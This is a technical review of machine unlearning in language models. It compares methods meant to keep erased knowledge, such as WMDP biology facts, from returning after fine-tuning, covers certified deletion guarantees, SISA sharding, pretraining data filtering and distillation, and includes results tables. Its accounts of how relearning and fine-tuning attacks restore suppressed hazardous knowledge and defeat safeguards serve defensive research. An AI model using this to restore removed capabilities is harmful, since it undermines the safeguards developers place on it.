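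Other results don't fit a simple split between pretraining and fine-tuning:

- On MUSE, the BBC articles that came back almost word for word were themselves a product of fine-tuning. They had survived an even later round of unlearning.
- NPO's effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly survived fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, so a late change can be fairly durable if it is strong enough.
- In the ten-task experiment with images, repeated practice made even recently learned tasks resistant to forgetting.

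These results make more sense if a behaviour's durability depends on how much training it received, how far that training moved the weights, and whether later training data still involves it. Pretraining knowledge usually has the advantage on all three, which makes it look as though it lasts because it was learned earlier.

An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching a model invented facts at different stages, with the same number of repetitions and the same learning rate. If savings differed between the early and late facts after identical later updates, that would show that timing matters by itself. Repeating the experiment with more repetitions of the late facts would show how much extra training makes up for a late start.

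## Training methods meant to make erasure last

Ordinary unlearning trains a model to fail on the forget set with its current weights, but the loss does not depend on how the model will behave after those weights change. Hardening is extra training meant to make unlearning survive later updates.

A developer can't know in advance what later updates will contain, so some hardening methods train against a substitute, such as an unrelated task, a small shift in the weights, or simulated fine-tuning. Others try to make the unlearning hard to reverse under any update, by moving the weights a long way or by suppressing different parts of the forget set separately.

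### A penalty from an unrelated task

Wang and colleagues ran their six fine-tuning tasks to test a method of their own, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU). They adapted it from invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to make predictions that hold across several different datasets. They treat a later fine-tuning task as one more dataset and add a penalty to the unlearning loss:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the task loss at w = 1)²

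The unlearning loss is the usual NPO or RMU loss, including its retain term. The task loss is the model's error on an unrelated dataset, which in most experiments is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The number w multiplies the model's output scores and stays at 1, so it never changes an answer. It is included only so that the program can calculate how the task loss would change if w were slightly larger or smaller.

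Wang and colleagues reason that if the task loss is already flat, fine-tuning on that task won't disturb the unlearning much. But the penalty measures the slope for only one number, while fine-tuning follows the slopes for billions of weights. Suppose a model gives two possible answers scores of 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. The slope is the average score, 1.76, minus the score of the correct answer, so it is −0.24 when the first answer is correct and 1.76 when the second is. If the first answer is correct 88% of the time, the slopes average to zero and so the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore vanishes when the model's confidence matches its accuracy, even if the model still has more to learn.

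ILU's results support it more strongly than this theory does. The table shows forget quality, defined as 1 minus accuracy, on the WMDP biology questions for Zephyr-7B. The original model scores 0.36, and guessing would score 0.75.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | Average over six tasks | Worst of the six tasks | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 57.5% |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 57.6% |
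| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 56.7% |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 55.5% |

With RMU, ILU prevented most of the recovery without reducing general knowledge. The gain with NPO is smaller than it looks, because 4 of the 9 points were present before any fine-tuning. GSM8K was both the penalty dataset and one of the six test tasks, but ILU did about as well on the other five.

On MUSE, the copying score for erased news articles stayed at zero in nearly all runs with ILU, whereas fine-tuning on WinoGrande brought it back up to 57 after plain NPO. Fine-tuning restored more of the model's ability to answer questions about the articles. After WinoGrande, the model with ILU scored 48.7 on these questions, compared with 65.0 without ILU and 63.9 before any unlearning.

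Using three datasets for the penalty worked no better than using GSM8K alone, and with NPO it lowered the MMLU score to 51.7%. Using the forget set for the penalty also worked less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unlearning and penalty terms then conflict, since unlearning lowers accuracy on the forget set while the penalty may raise it. A penalty strength of λ = 0.05 gave little protection, and values above 0.1 could weaken the unlearning.

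### Flattening the forget loss

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a general training technique that researchers have applied to unlearning. Instead of lowering the forget loss only at the current weights, it lowers the worst value of that loss anywhere nearby:

minimise over the weights: the largest forget loss at (weights + shift), for any shift of length ρ or less

At each step, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then uses it to update the weights from before that move. Over many steps, this brings the weights to a region where small changes to them have little effect on forgetting.

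The earlier toy model, whose output is a gate g times a stored value k, shows why SAM could favour removal over suppression. A nearly closed gate (g = 0.1, k = 5) and a reduced stored value (g = 1, k = 0.5) both give an output of 0.5. But the worst shift of length 0.1 in g and k raises the output to 1.0 in the first case and only to 0.62 in the second. SAM would therefore push towards the second, in which the model holds less of the erased item.

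Wang and colleagues compared SAM with ILU by retraining Zephyr-7B for one pass on 60 random passages from the WMDP forget set, a harsher test than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

| Method | Forget quality before | Forget quality after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
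| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Plain RMU and NPO fell to the level of the original model. Hardening prevented more than half of the loss in every case. SAM did best, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its targeting relearning directly, whereas they trained ILU only against arithmetic.

The comparison doesn't measure general ability, which matters for SAM. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) combined SAM with NPO on the Harry Potter part of MUSE. As unlearning went on, the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep dropped to nearly zero. They also report a catastrophic collapse when they retrained a model unlearned this way. This is a loss of general ability, a different failure from recovering the erased knowledge.

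In another test, SAM did make recovery worse. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, used two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. They unlearned two of TOFU's fictitious authors and, separately, facts about real people from the FaithUn benchmark. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the erased examples and tested it on the rest. The table gives the highest score on those remaining examples, so lower is better.

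| Erased facts and model | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama | 18.2 | 22.6 |
| TOFU, Qwen | 18.8 | 23.2 |
| FaithUn, Llama | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| FaithUn, Qwen | 8.9 | 13.3 |

SAM also did worse in all four cases when retraining used 30% of the examples, and when it used 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the erased facts.

These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' because the starting points were so different. NPO had unlearned Zephyr-7B only lightly, which left much for SAM to protect. On TOFU, the plain NPO models barely recovered, since the score measures shared wording and was already about 18 before retraining. On FaithUn, NPO had cut the Llama model's score on retained facts from 89% to 56%, and SAM lowered it further, to 51%. Extra flattening may do more harm than good when unlearning is already this strong.

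Many outside tests of hardening, including all three of these SAM comparisons, come from researchers proposing a rival method. These researchers have less reason to search for the best settings for a baseline than for their own method, so their results should also be read with some caution.

Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, applies the same idea to both activations and weights. They first train a small classifier to recognise harmful material from a model's activations, including activations shifted in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They then freeze the classifier and train the model until the classifier classifies its activations on forget-set text as harmless. This part defends mainly against prompts meant to get around the unlearning. To protect against weight changes, they apply SAM to the forget loss and remove conflicts between the forget and retain gradients.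 They report that PRISM is more resistant than earlier methods on WMDP and MUSE and better balances forgetting with general ability.

### Rehearsing the later training

Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) replace SAM's single shift with simulated fine-tuning. The method starts from an unlearned model and repeats roughly these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy, as someone might after release.
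2. Measure how well the copy resists on the erased material. In one version, a copy resists well if its predictions are as uncertain as possible.
3. Calculate how the copy's weights should have differed to make it resist better.
4. Apply that change to the original model, along with a term that protects its other abilities.

Calculating exactly how the original weights affected the copy means tracing the effect back through every simulated step. The usual shortcut is to treat the copy's gradient as if it were the original's. Even so, the simulations take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues compared the methods' computing requirements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same six unrelated tasks. They also included latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations during unlearning so that it learns to suppress the knowledge despite the disturbance.

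| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average over six tasks | MMLU before fine-tuning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 57.8% | 21 minutes |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 57.7% | 118 minutes |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 58.6% | 7,442 minutes |

TAR took just over five days to reach the same average that ILU reached in about two hours. TAR preserved slightly more general knowledge, though every method in the table lowered the model's score several points from its original 62.4%. A developer hardening one model before release could spend five days on it, but a company that carries out a deletion request every week would be running TAR for most of each week, and larger models would take longer.

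TAR also failed on image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it after three initial unlearning methods, and it added no resistance to any of them. They describe TAR as successful on language models, so their result doesn't show that it fails in general. The classifiers had memorised individual unusual pictures, whose erasure may be harder to protect by rehearsal than the erasure of knowledge about a subject. Their version of TAR also kept the model's activations close to those of the model produced by the initial unlearning. If that model's weights had barely moved from the original, this constraint would have made it harder to move them further.

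### Moving the weights away from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned classifiers resisted recovery better when their weights were further from the original's. They turned this into three training methods:

- **Weight distortion** adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, which would move a network with 11 million weights a total distance of about 66.
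- **Weight distance regularization** trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The loss is roughly the retain loss minus a multiple of that distance.
- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, while keeping it low at the current weights. The aim is to put a barrier between the two models.

The first two methods were much more resistant than earlier ones. Connectivity-based fine-tuning was less effective, probably because it acts on the weights only indirectly, through the model's outputs. When applied after other unlearning methods, weight distance regularization and connectivity-based fine-tuning both added substantial resistance, while TAR added none in the same tests. The exception was a model already treated with weight distortion, which left little room for improvement.

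Adding noise takes little compute, but it damages everything the model knows. Training on the retain set then has to restore the part worth keeping, which takes much more. For an image classifier, the developer has the complete retain set, which was 49,500 pictures in these experiments. Siddiqui and colleagues gave each method 100 passes through the data, a third as many as the original training, though they report that their methods already did better than others after one pass. For a language model, the retain set is in principle everything else in the pretraining data. Repairing the model with a small sample would lose much of the knowledge the sample didn't cover, and repairing it with all the data would come close to retraining.

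Dang and colleagues add noise for a different purpose, to protect the model's answers to harmless questions. They add it to the activations that the model has to imitate on ordinary text, and they say their method doesn't erase the hidden knowledge. Weight distortion seems to help because it moves the weights away from where the knowledge was stored, not because it is random.

### Suppressing each part of the forget set separately

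Retraining on some erased facts can restore others if a single mechanism suppresses them all. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to create several mechanisms instead. They split the forget set into parts and unlearn it in stages. With three parts, A, B and C, the stages are:

| Stage | Model must forget | Model must keep |
|---|---|---|
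| 1 | A | B, C and the retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The retain set |

In the first stage, the model has to keep performing well on B and C, so it can't suppress A with a mechanism that also suppresses them. The second stage adds a mechanism that suppresses A and B but not C, and the third adds one that suppresses all three.

In the toy model, C sits behind one gate, B behind two and A behind three. Training on B reopens B's two gates, which also restores C, but one of A's gates stays closed. Training on A reopens all three gates and restores everything, so the protection works in only one direction. Qian and colleagues saw this in a small classifier with two parts. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A still raised accuracy on B to 96% after layered unlearning.

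They then tested three parts on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, using RMU and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. They retrained the models on either multiple-choice questions or raw text about the same material. The table averages their accuracy figures for the parts left out of retraining, grouped by whether the part used for retraining was unlearned later or earlier than the tested part.

| Method | Questions, later part to earlier | Questions, earlier part to later | Raw text, later part to earlier | Raw text, earlier part to later |
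|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 41% | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Layered RMU | 30% | 47% | 41% | 52% |
| SimNPO | 51% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Layered SimNPO | 43% | 41% | 45% | 39% |

Layered RMU is much more resistant to retraining in one direction and slightly less resistant in the other. Averaged over both directions, it beats ordinary RMU by 4 points when the retraining data are questions and by less than 1 point when they are raw text. Layered SimNPO has an advantage of about 9 points with both kinds of data. The raw-text results matter more for deployment updates because continued pretraining uses almost only raw text.

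The developer can choose the order of the stages. Whatever goes first gets the most protection, so the most dangerous material belongs in part A. But retraining on part A itself removes all the barriers, and the developer can't control which part a later update resembles.

Processing deletion requests one at a time looks like layered unlearning, because the data for future requests is still in the retain set when the company handles the first one. But each stage of layered unlearning trains again on all the earlier parts, while a company has normally deleted the data from earlier requests. That may be one reason why ordinary deletions done in sequence tend to undo each other and layered unlearning doesn't.

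The method also takes more computation than ordinary unlearning and needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to tell each pair of parts apart, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues suspect that layering narrows the gap between how well related and unrelated data bring knowledge back, but they did not test fine-tuning on unrelated data.

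### Short rehearsals and long deployments

Resistance to a short period of fine-tuning may not last through a long one. SAM is the simplest example because it protects only within a distance ρ of the current weights. Suppose ρ is ten times the length of a typical training step. The model leaves the protected region after 10 steps if they all go in the same direction, or after about 100 if their directions are unrelated, because the distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps. One pass through GSM8K at ten problems per step takes about 750 steps. In the toy model, three steps moved the gate by 0.71, about seven times the shift of 0.1 used to illustrate SAM.

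Beyond that distance, SAM doesn't necessarily fail, but nothing in its training covers what happens. The same applies to any penalty on gradients. The dot-product formula describes one step from the current weights, and over many steps the effects add up:

total change in F ≈ −η × sum over steps of (gradient of F · gradient of N)

F is the loss on the forget set and N is the loss on the new data, and the program recalculates both gradients at each step. Hardening can make the first terms of the sum small, but the gradients change as the weights move. Even small positive terms can add up to a full recovery over a thousand steps.

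Rehearsal has a similar limit, because the simulated fine-tuning has a fixed length and uses particular data. Li, Tao and colleagues cite the work behind TAR as showing that a defence covering only the early steps of an attack can fail against later ones, so they rehearse several lengths of training in their own method. A short test can also be misleading. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a model that had unlearned BBC news articles with NPO could recover them after more than 100 steps of retraining on some of the articles, so a test that stopped earlier might have missed the failure.

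The hardening is also vulnerable because it consists of weight changes made late in training. A later update can weaken these changes as easily as it can weaken the unlearning they protect.

ILU has the best published evidence that its unlearning lasts through longer training. Wang and colleagues trained for at least two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps for GSM8K, and forget quality fell only slightly over the whole run. Yet RMU with ILU lost 14 points after a far shorter run, a single pass through 60 forget-set passages, so the content of an update can matter more than its length. Each run covered a single task, so it is unknown how ILU would hold up over a year of different updates.

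### Whether hardened models can still learn

A model that hardly changes during fine-tuning will resist recovery of the erased knowledge, but it will be of little use to a developer who wants to update it. Hardening should block the return of that knowledge while still letting the model learn other things.

Wang and colleagues found no sign that ILU makes a model worse at learning new tasks. After fine-tuning on the six tasks, average accuracy on them was 82.4% for RMU alone and 82.3% for RMU with ILU. For NPO, it was 80.3% alone and 81.2% with ILU. But they trained until accuracy stopped improving, so a model that learned more slowly could have caught up by taking more steps.

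Li, Tao and colleagues studied the conflict directly. They point out that methods like TAR check general ability on the model before the simulated fine-tuning, so a model that had become hard to teach would still pass. Adding a penalty when the fine-tuned copy's answers on retained data differ from those the model gave before fine-tuning creates another problem, because it also penalizes the changes that ordinary learning causes.

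Update-matched unlearning (UMU) compares two models that have received the same update. It creates the update by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the erased answers and recording the changes to its weights. UMU adds these changes to the model being trained and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model. It then trains the first model to keep the erased answers suppressed after the update and to match the updated frozen copy's answers on retained data. Changes that the update makes to both models cancel out, so the matching penalty covers only the differences that this training introduces. Short trials on AGNews, a news-sorting task, help choose which saved version to release.

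The table shows how the choice of comparison affects results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All the models started from gradient ascent with a retain loss. The first column of results gives the score on the remaining erased facts after retraining on a tenth of the erased facts, and the second gives accuracy on AGNews after fine-tuning.

| Hardening | Weight on the retain comparison | Erased facts (lower is better) | News task (higher is better) |
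|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Compared with the model before the update | 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| UMU, compared after the same update | 1 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| Compared with the model before the update | 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| UMU, compared after the same update | 3 | 11.3 | 84.6% |

Both comparisons gave nearly the same protection, but the older one made the model worse at learning the new task, and more so as its weight increased. A developer who looked only at recovery would have picked the model that learned worst. UMU scored higher than the model without hardening, though slightly below the 86.7% of the model before unlearning. The difference between the comparisons doesn't come only from choosing versions by their AGNews results, because without that selection UMU still scored 82.4% on the news task, compared with 76.2% for the older comparison.

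Fine-tuning on AGNews also brought back little of the erased material. Over 891 training steps, the forget-set score rose from 19.3 to 22.2 with gradient ascent and from 18.5 to 19.3 with UMU.

UMU reduced recovery from retraining on erased facts by an average of 28.8 points over three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two models, and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. It didn't prevent recovery altogether. On TOFU, retraining raised the score of the Llama model unlearned with RMU from 14.0 to 88.0 without UMU, and from 13.7 to 52.3 with it. For NPO on FaithUn with Llama, the reported general ability score was 52.6 without UMU and 36.4 with it. SAM scored 51.9 there, which conflicts with the paper's statement that UMU preserved general ability better than SAM, so either the 36.4 or the statement may be a mistake.

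UMU's rehearsals train only a small set of added weights, and the tests that changed all of a model's weights covered only TOFU with Llama. Each unlearned model also needs its own rehearsal. SAM was the only other hardening method in the main comparison, so it is unclear whether UMU protects better than ILU, or whether ILU would keep its advantage if every model were tested with the same number of training steps.

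## What is guaranteed when the data was never learned

Researchers can test hardening only against the updates they think of. To rule out recovery under every possible update, a developer needs the unlearned model to be statistically the same as the reference model, so that later training has no remnant of the data to bring back.

The comparison has to be statistical because training is partly random. The weights start at random values and the data arrives in random order, so two training runs on the same dataset produce different models. The reference model is therefore a distribution of possible models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, accept a method as unlearning only if the models it produces have exactly the same distribution as models trained without the deleted data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning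 by the same standard.

### Why identical models stay identical

Let U be the weights of the unlearned model and R the weights of the reference model. Both are random, and suppose they have the same distribution. An update is a procedure T that turns old weights into new ones:

new weights = T(old weights, z)

Here z is everything that comes from outside the model, such as the new training data and the random order in which the model sees it. Persistence follows in four steps:

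1. Fix z and pick any set of models E, such as all the models that can recite a certain phone number. Let E′ be the set of models that the update would turn into members of E.
2. The updated unlearned model is in E exactly when U was in E′ before the update. Likewise, the updated reference model is in E exactly when R was in E′.
3. U and R have the same distribution, so they are equally likely to be in E′. The two updated models are therefore equally likely to be in E.
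4. This holds for every z, so it also holds when z is random, as long as z doesn't depend on the forget set or on the model from before the deletion.

Since E could be any set, the two updated models have the same distribution, and the same argument applies to every later update.

The proof holds for any update T, including fine-tuning, rounding, test-time training and reinforcement learning on users' reactions to the current model. The persistence gap is therefore zero on average after every update. One unlearned model and one reference model can still differ by chance, just as two reference models can.

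The guarantee requires the weights to have the same distribution as those of a model that never learned the data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching outputs would be enough. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the first model to copy the reference model's output probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the copy learned it much faster than the reference model. The same thing happened when the erased skills were multiplication and division. A model can therefore score perfectly on the usual tests of unlearning even if its knowledge has only been suppressed.

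### An approximate version

Exact equality is a lot to ask, so researchers often settle for a weaker condition with two settings, ε and δ. For every set of models E,

P(U is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in E) + δ

where P means probability. With ε and δ both at zero, the two distributions are identical. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, also require the same inequality with U and R swapped. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, require it in one direction only, since they see no harm in evidence that a company really did retrain.

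The same proof works here. The probability that U is in E′ is at most e^ε times the probability that R is in E′, plus δ, so the same bound holds for E after the update. Even after a thousand updates, ε and δ are unchanged. Differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record, has the same rule, called post-processing.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε and δ. Suppose that after a year of updates the reference model has a 2% chance of being able to recite the phone number. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, the unlearned model's chance is at most 2.3%. With ε at 3 and the same δ, the limit is about 40%. Gupta and colleagues worry that companies will advertise guaranteed deletion while using settings this loose, and recommend that any public claim include the values of ε and δ.

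Training the original model with differential privacy can provide such a bound, because it limits how much any one record can change the distribution of models. The model then satisfies the inequality for a single deleted record before any unlearning. But ε grows in proportion to the number of deleted records. If it is 0.5 for one record, it is 10 for twenty, and e^10 is about 22,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Bourtoule and colleagues also object that deletion requires a record to have no influence, while differential privacy has to leave each record some influence for the model to learn.

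### When updates depend on the erased data

The proof fails if z depends on the forget set, most obviously when an update contains the erased data. If the reference model gets the same update, the gap stays at zero, but both models have now learned the data. If the deletion is meant to cover later updates too, the reference model shouldn't get that update, and the two models immediately diverge.

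Updates can also depend on the model's outputs from before the deletion. Old logs are one example, but Chourasia and Shah found a less obvious one, in which the information survives in the choice of who else asks to be deleted. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the records, and deletion means summing the remaining records again, which is exact retraining. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive record does.

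| | The record is −1 | The record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All records | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records people delete | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Sum published after deletion | 2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react, but sees only the last sum, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. In a realistic version, an attack on a published model reveals that a man's data was in the training set, and many members of his group ask for deletion. The retrained model then contains unusually little information about that group, which reveals that he belongs to it.

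New training data could carry information in the same way. If a model's answers about a private person led people to write about her online, a web crawl after the deletion would include what they wrote.

Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can meet the exact guarantee that Gupta and colleagues designed for such requests and still expose a deleted record. In their construction, an observer can identify a record deleted at the tenth request with a probability above 99%, from a single model published afterwards. Their remedy is to add differential privacy for the records that remain. The total bound is then

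total ε = ε for deletion + p × ε for the remaining records

where p is the number of earlier published models that the requests could react to. (They measure closeness slightly differently, but a smaller ε again means a stronger guarantee.) With 0.1 for deletion and 0.05 for the remaining records, requests that react to twelve earlier models give a total of 0.7. A system that publishes a new model every two hours gets there in a day, and after a month the total is 18, too large to promise anything.

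The guarantee can also be weakened by information that a company keeps but doesn't publish, such as partial results that speed up later deletions. Each published model may satisfy the guarantee while the stored results still depend on the deleted record and slightly affect every later model. Suppose the record's influence on a stored result raises the chance that each release has some feature from 49% to 51%. One release reveals almost nothing. Over 10,000 releases, the feature would appear about 5,100 times with that influence and 4,900 times without it, and an observer who guesses from the count is right about 98% of the time. Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can satisfy the approximate guarantee for any ε above zero and still eventually reveal the record through such stored results. They therefore require deletion methods to keep no hidden data that a deleted record could have influenced.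 If a method meets their requirements, the guarantee covers someone who sees every later model, not just the first.

### Retraining in shards

To make exact unlearning cheaper than full retraining, Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data one slice at a time, and save the weights before each new slice.
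3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete a record, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, they measured how much faster this was than full retraining:

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
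| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | 39 | 1.36 times | about 19 points |

The accuracy loss comes from giving each model only a twentieth of the data. The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Starting from networks already trained on other pictures reduced the loss to about two points.

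The speed-up shrinks because requests soon reach most of the shards. Eight random requests handled together fall in about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 fall in about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. Slicing always saves some time, but it requires storing many copies of the weights.

A company that keeps training a model after release could treat each update as a new slice. Deleting a recent record would then take little compute. Deleting one from the original training data would mean repeating every later update to that shard's model, so the company would have to keep all the update data.

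SISA's guarantee also requires that deletion requests don't depend on the published models. Gupta and colleagues show why with a dataset that contains every example twice, split into three shards whose models can only look up examples they have seen. The majority vote is right when the two copies of an example are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the examples. If people then delete exactly the examples that the vote gets right, every remaining example has both copies in one shard, and the vote gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would divide the remaining data afresh and get about two thirds right again.

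They confirmed the problem on three image datasets, using networks with public weights. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose network was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had matched to half of the shards. Afterwards, those shards' networks tended to be less accurate than the others, which wouldn't happen after full retraining.

The solution is to add enough noise to the published predictions to hide how the data was divided. Every prediction uses up some of the protection, so the company must eventually retrain everything. Gupta and colleagues admit that their theorem gives no useful numbers in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorem requires defeated their own attack, with a modest loss of accuracy.

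Most of this evidence comes from small networks, and recent work has continued to use them. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which developers mostly use for images.

### Certified methods and large language models

SISA has to be in place before training begins, so it can't certify a language model that already exists, which Qiu and colleagues call a serious practical limit. SISA also multiplies the number of models a company has to store. The versions they describe for language models therefore start from a finished base model and apply sharding only to its further training. Some freeze the base model and retrain only small added components. Their certificates cover a customer's fine-tuning records but not anything the base model learned in pretraining, the source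 of most hazardous knowledge and much personal data.

Other certified methods avoid retraining by using noise. In Chourasia and Shah's method, the company continues training the current model on the remaining records and adds random noise to every weight at each step. The noise gradually hides whatever the deleted record contributed. If the loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a single bowl, the number of steps needed for the deletion guarantee is

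steps ≥ 4κ × ln(ε for remaining records / ε for deleted records)

where κ compares how sharply the bowl curves in its steepest and flattest directions. If κ is 10 and the deletion guarantee is to be ten times as strict as the privacy guarantee, the method takes about 92 steps.

Each step uses every remaining record, which still takes relatively little compute for a small model that originally trained for hundreds of passes. Language models often go through their pretraining data only about once, so 92 passes would take far more compute than retraining from scratch. Their loss also isn't convex. Chourasia and Shah have a separate guarantee for non-convex losses, but it assumes an upper limit on the loss, and the standard next-token loss has none. Lee and colleagues also name non-convexity as an obstacle to exact unlearning in language models.

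A developer could get around this by pretraining only on data that nobody will ever ask to delete, then training a simple convex model on top of it with users' data. Gupta and colleagues point out that the guarantees for this approach hold even when deletion requests depend on the published models. This design would be a poor fit for a general chatbot, since most web-sized datasets contain something that someone might want deleted.

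### Filtering data before pretraining

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out the biology behind the WMDP questions. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. A keyword list first picked out suspicious documents. The strictest filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents, while another used a small classifier to review some of them and put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

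They compared the filtered models with models protected by Circuit Breakers, which is applied after training and is one of the methods that failed in the image classifiers. When they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, while the protection from Circuit Breakers quickly wore off. The persistence proof predicts this result, since a filtered model is close to being a reference model.

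The more demanding test was fine-tuning on the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it, over ten times as much as models protected after training. The proof doesn't guarantee this resistance, because training on the missing data is relearning. The filtered models resisted because they had to learn the subject from the beginning, with no remaining knowledge to speed up the process. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect obtaining good training text to be harder than running more steps, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

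They also found that choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model can score far above 25% without knowing any biology. They removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. In the earlier fine-tuning results, the NPO model's rise from 27% to 39% on Llama-3 could therefore partly reflect a model getting better at multiple-choice tests. Recovery to 58% or more is much harder to explain that way.

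Filtering did little to stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An agent with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what its model never learned.

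The experiment has other limits:

- The models were weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered about half of the WMDP biology questions, and none went through instruction training.
- Filtering by subject is imprecise. The filters deliberately removed too much, and they may still have missed relevant documents, so the filtered models are only approximate reference models.
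- The method may work only for knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

Filtering also can't help with a request that arrives after pretraining, unless the company pretrains the model again.

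### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean, the original model still relearned Korean quickly after it had learned to copy the reference model. A student that started from random weights and learned to copy the same teacher relearned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did.

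The persistence proof works because a student trained from scratch depends on its teacher only through the teacher's outputs. If the unlearned model and the reference model had identical outputs on the text used for copying, students trained on those outputs would have identical distributions of weights, and later updates would keep the distributions identical. The proof doesn't apply to a student that starts from the original model's weights, because those weights also depend on the forget set.

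Real unlearning methods don't match the reference model's outputs exactly. To test how much this matters, Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to a model, then trained a new student on the outputs of each resulting teacher. The students relearned the erased material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the erased problems and only 62% of the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible. Any trace of the erased material in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student.

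Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which resets the network only partly:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α controls how much of the old network is removed, and β controls the amount of noise. The damaged network then copies the unlearned model until it regains 95% of its performance on retained material. More damage slowed relearning of the removed material but made the repair take longer. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably on the Korean test, while arithmetic needed about 0.55 or more. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as retraining on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

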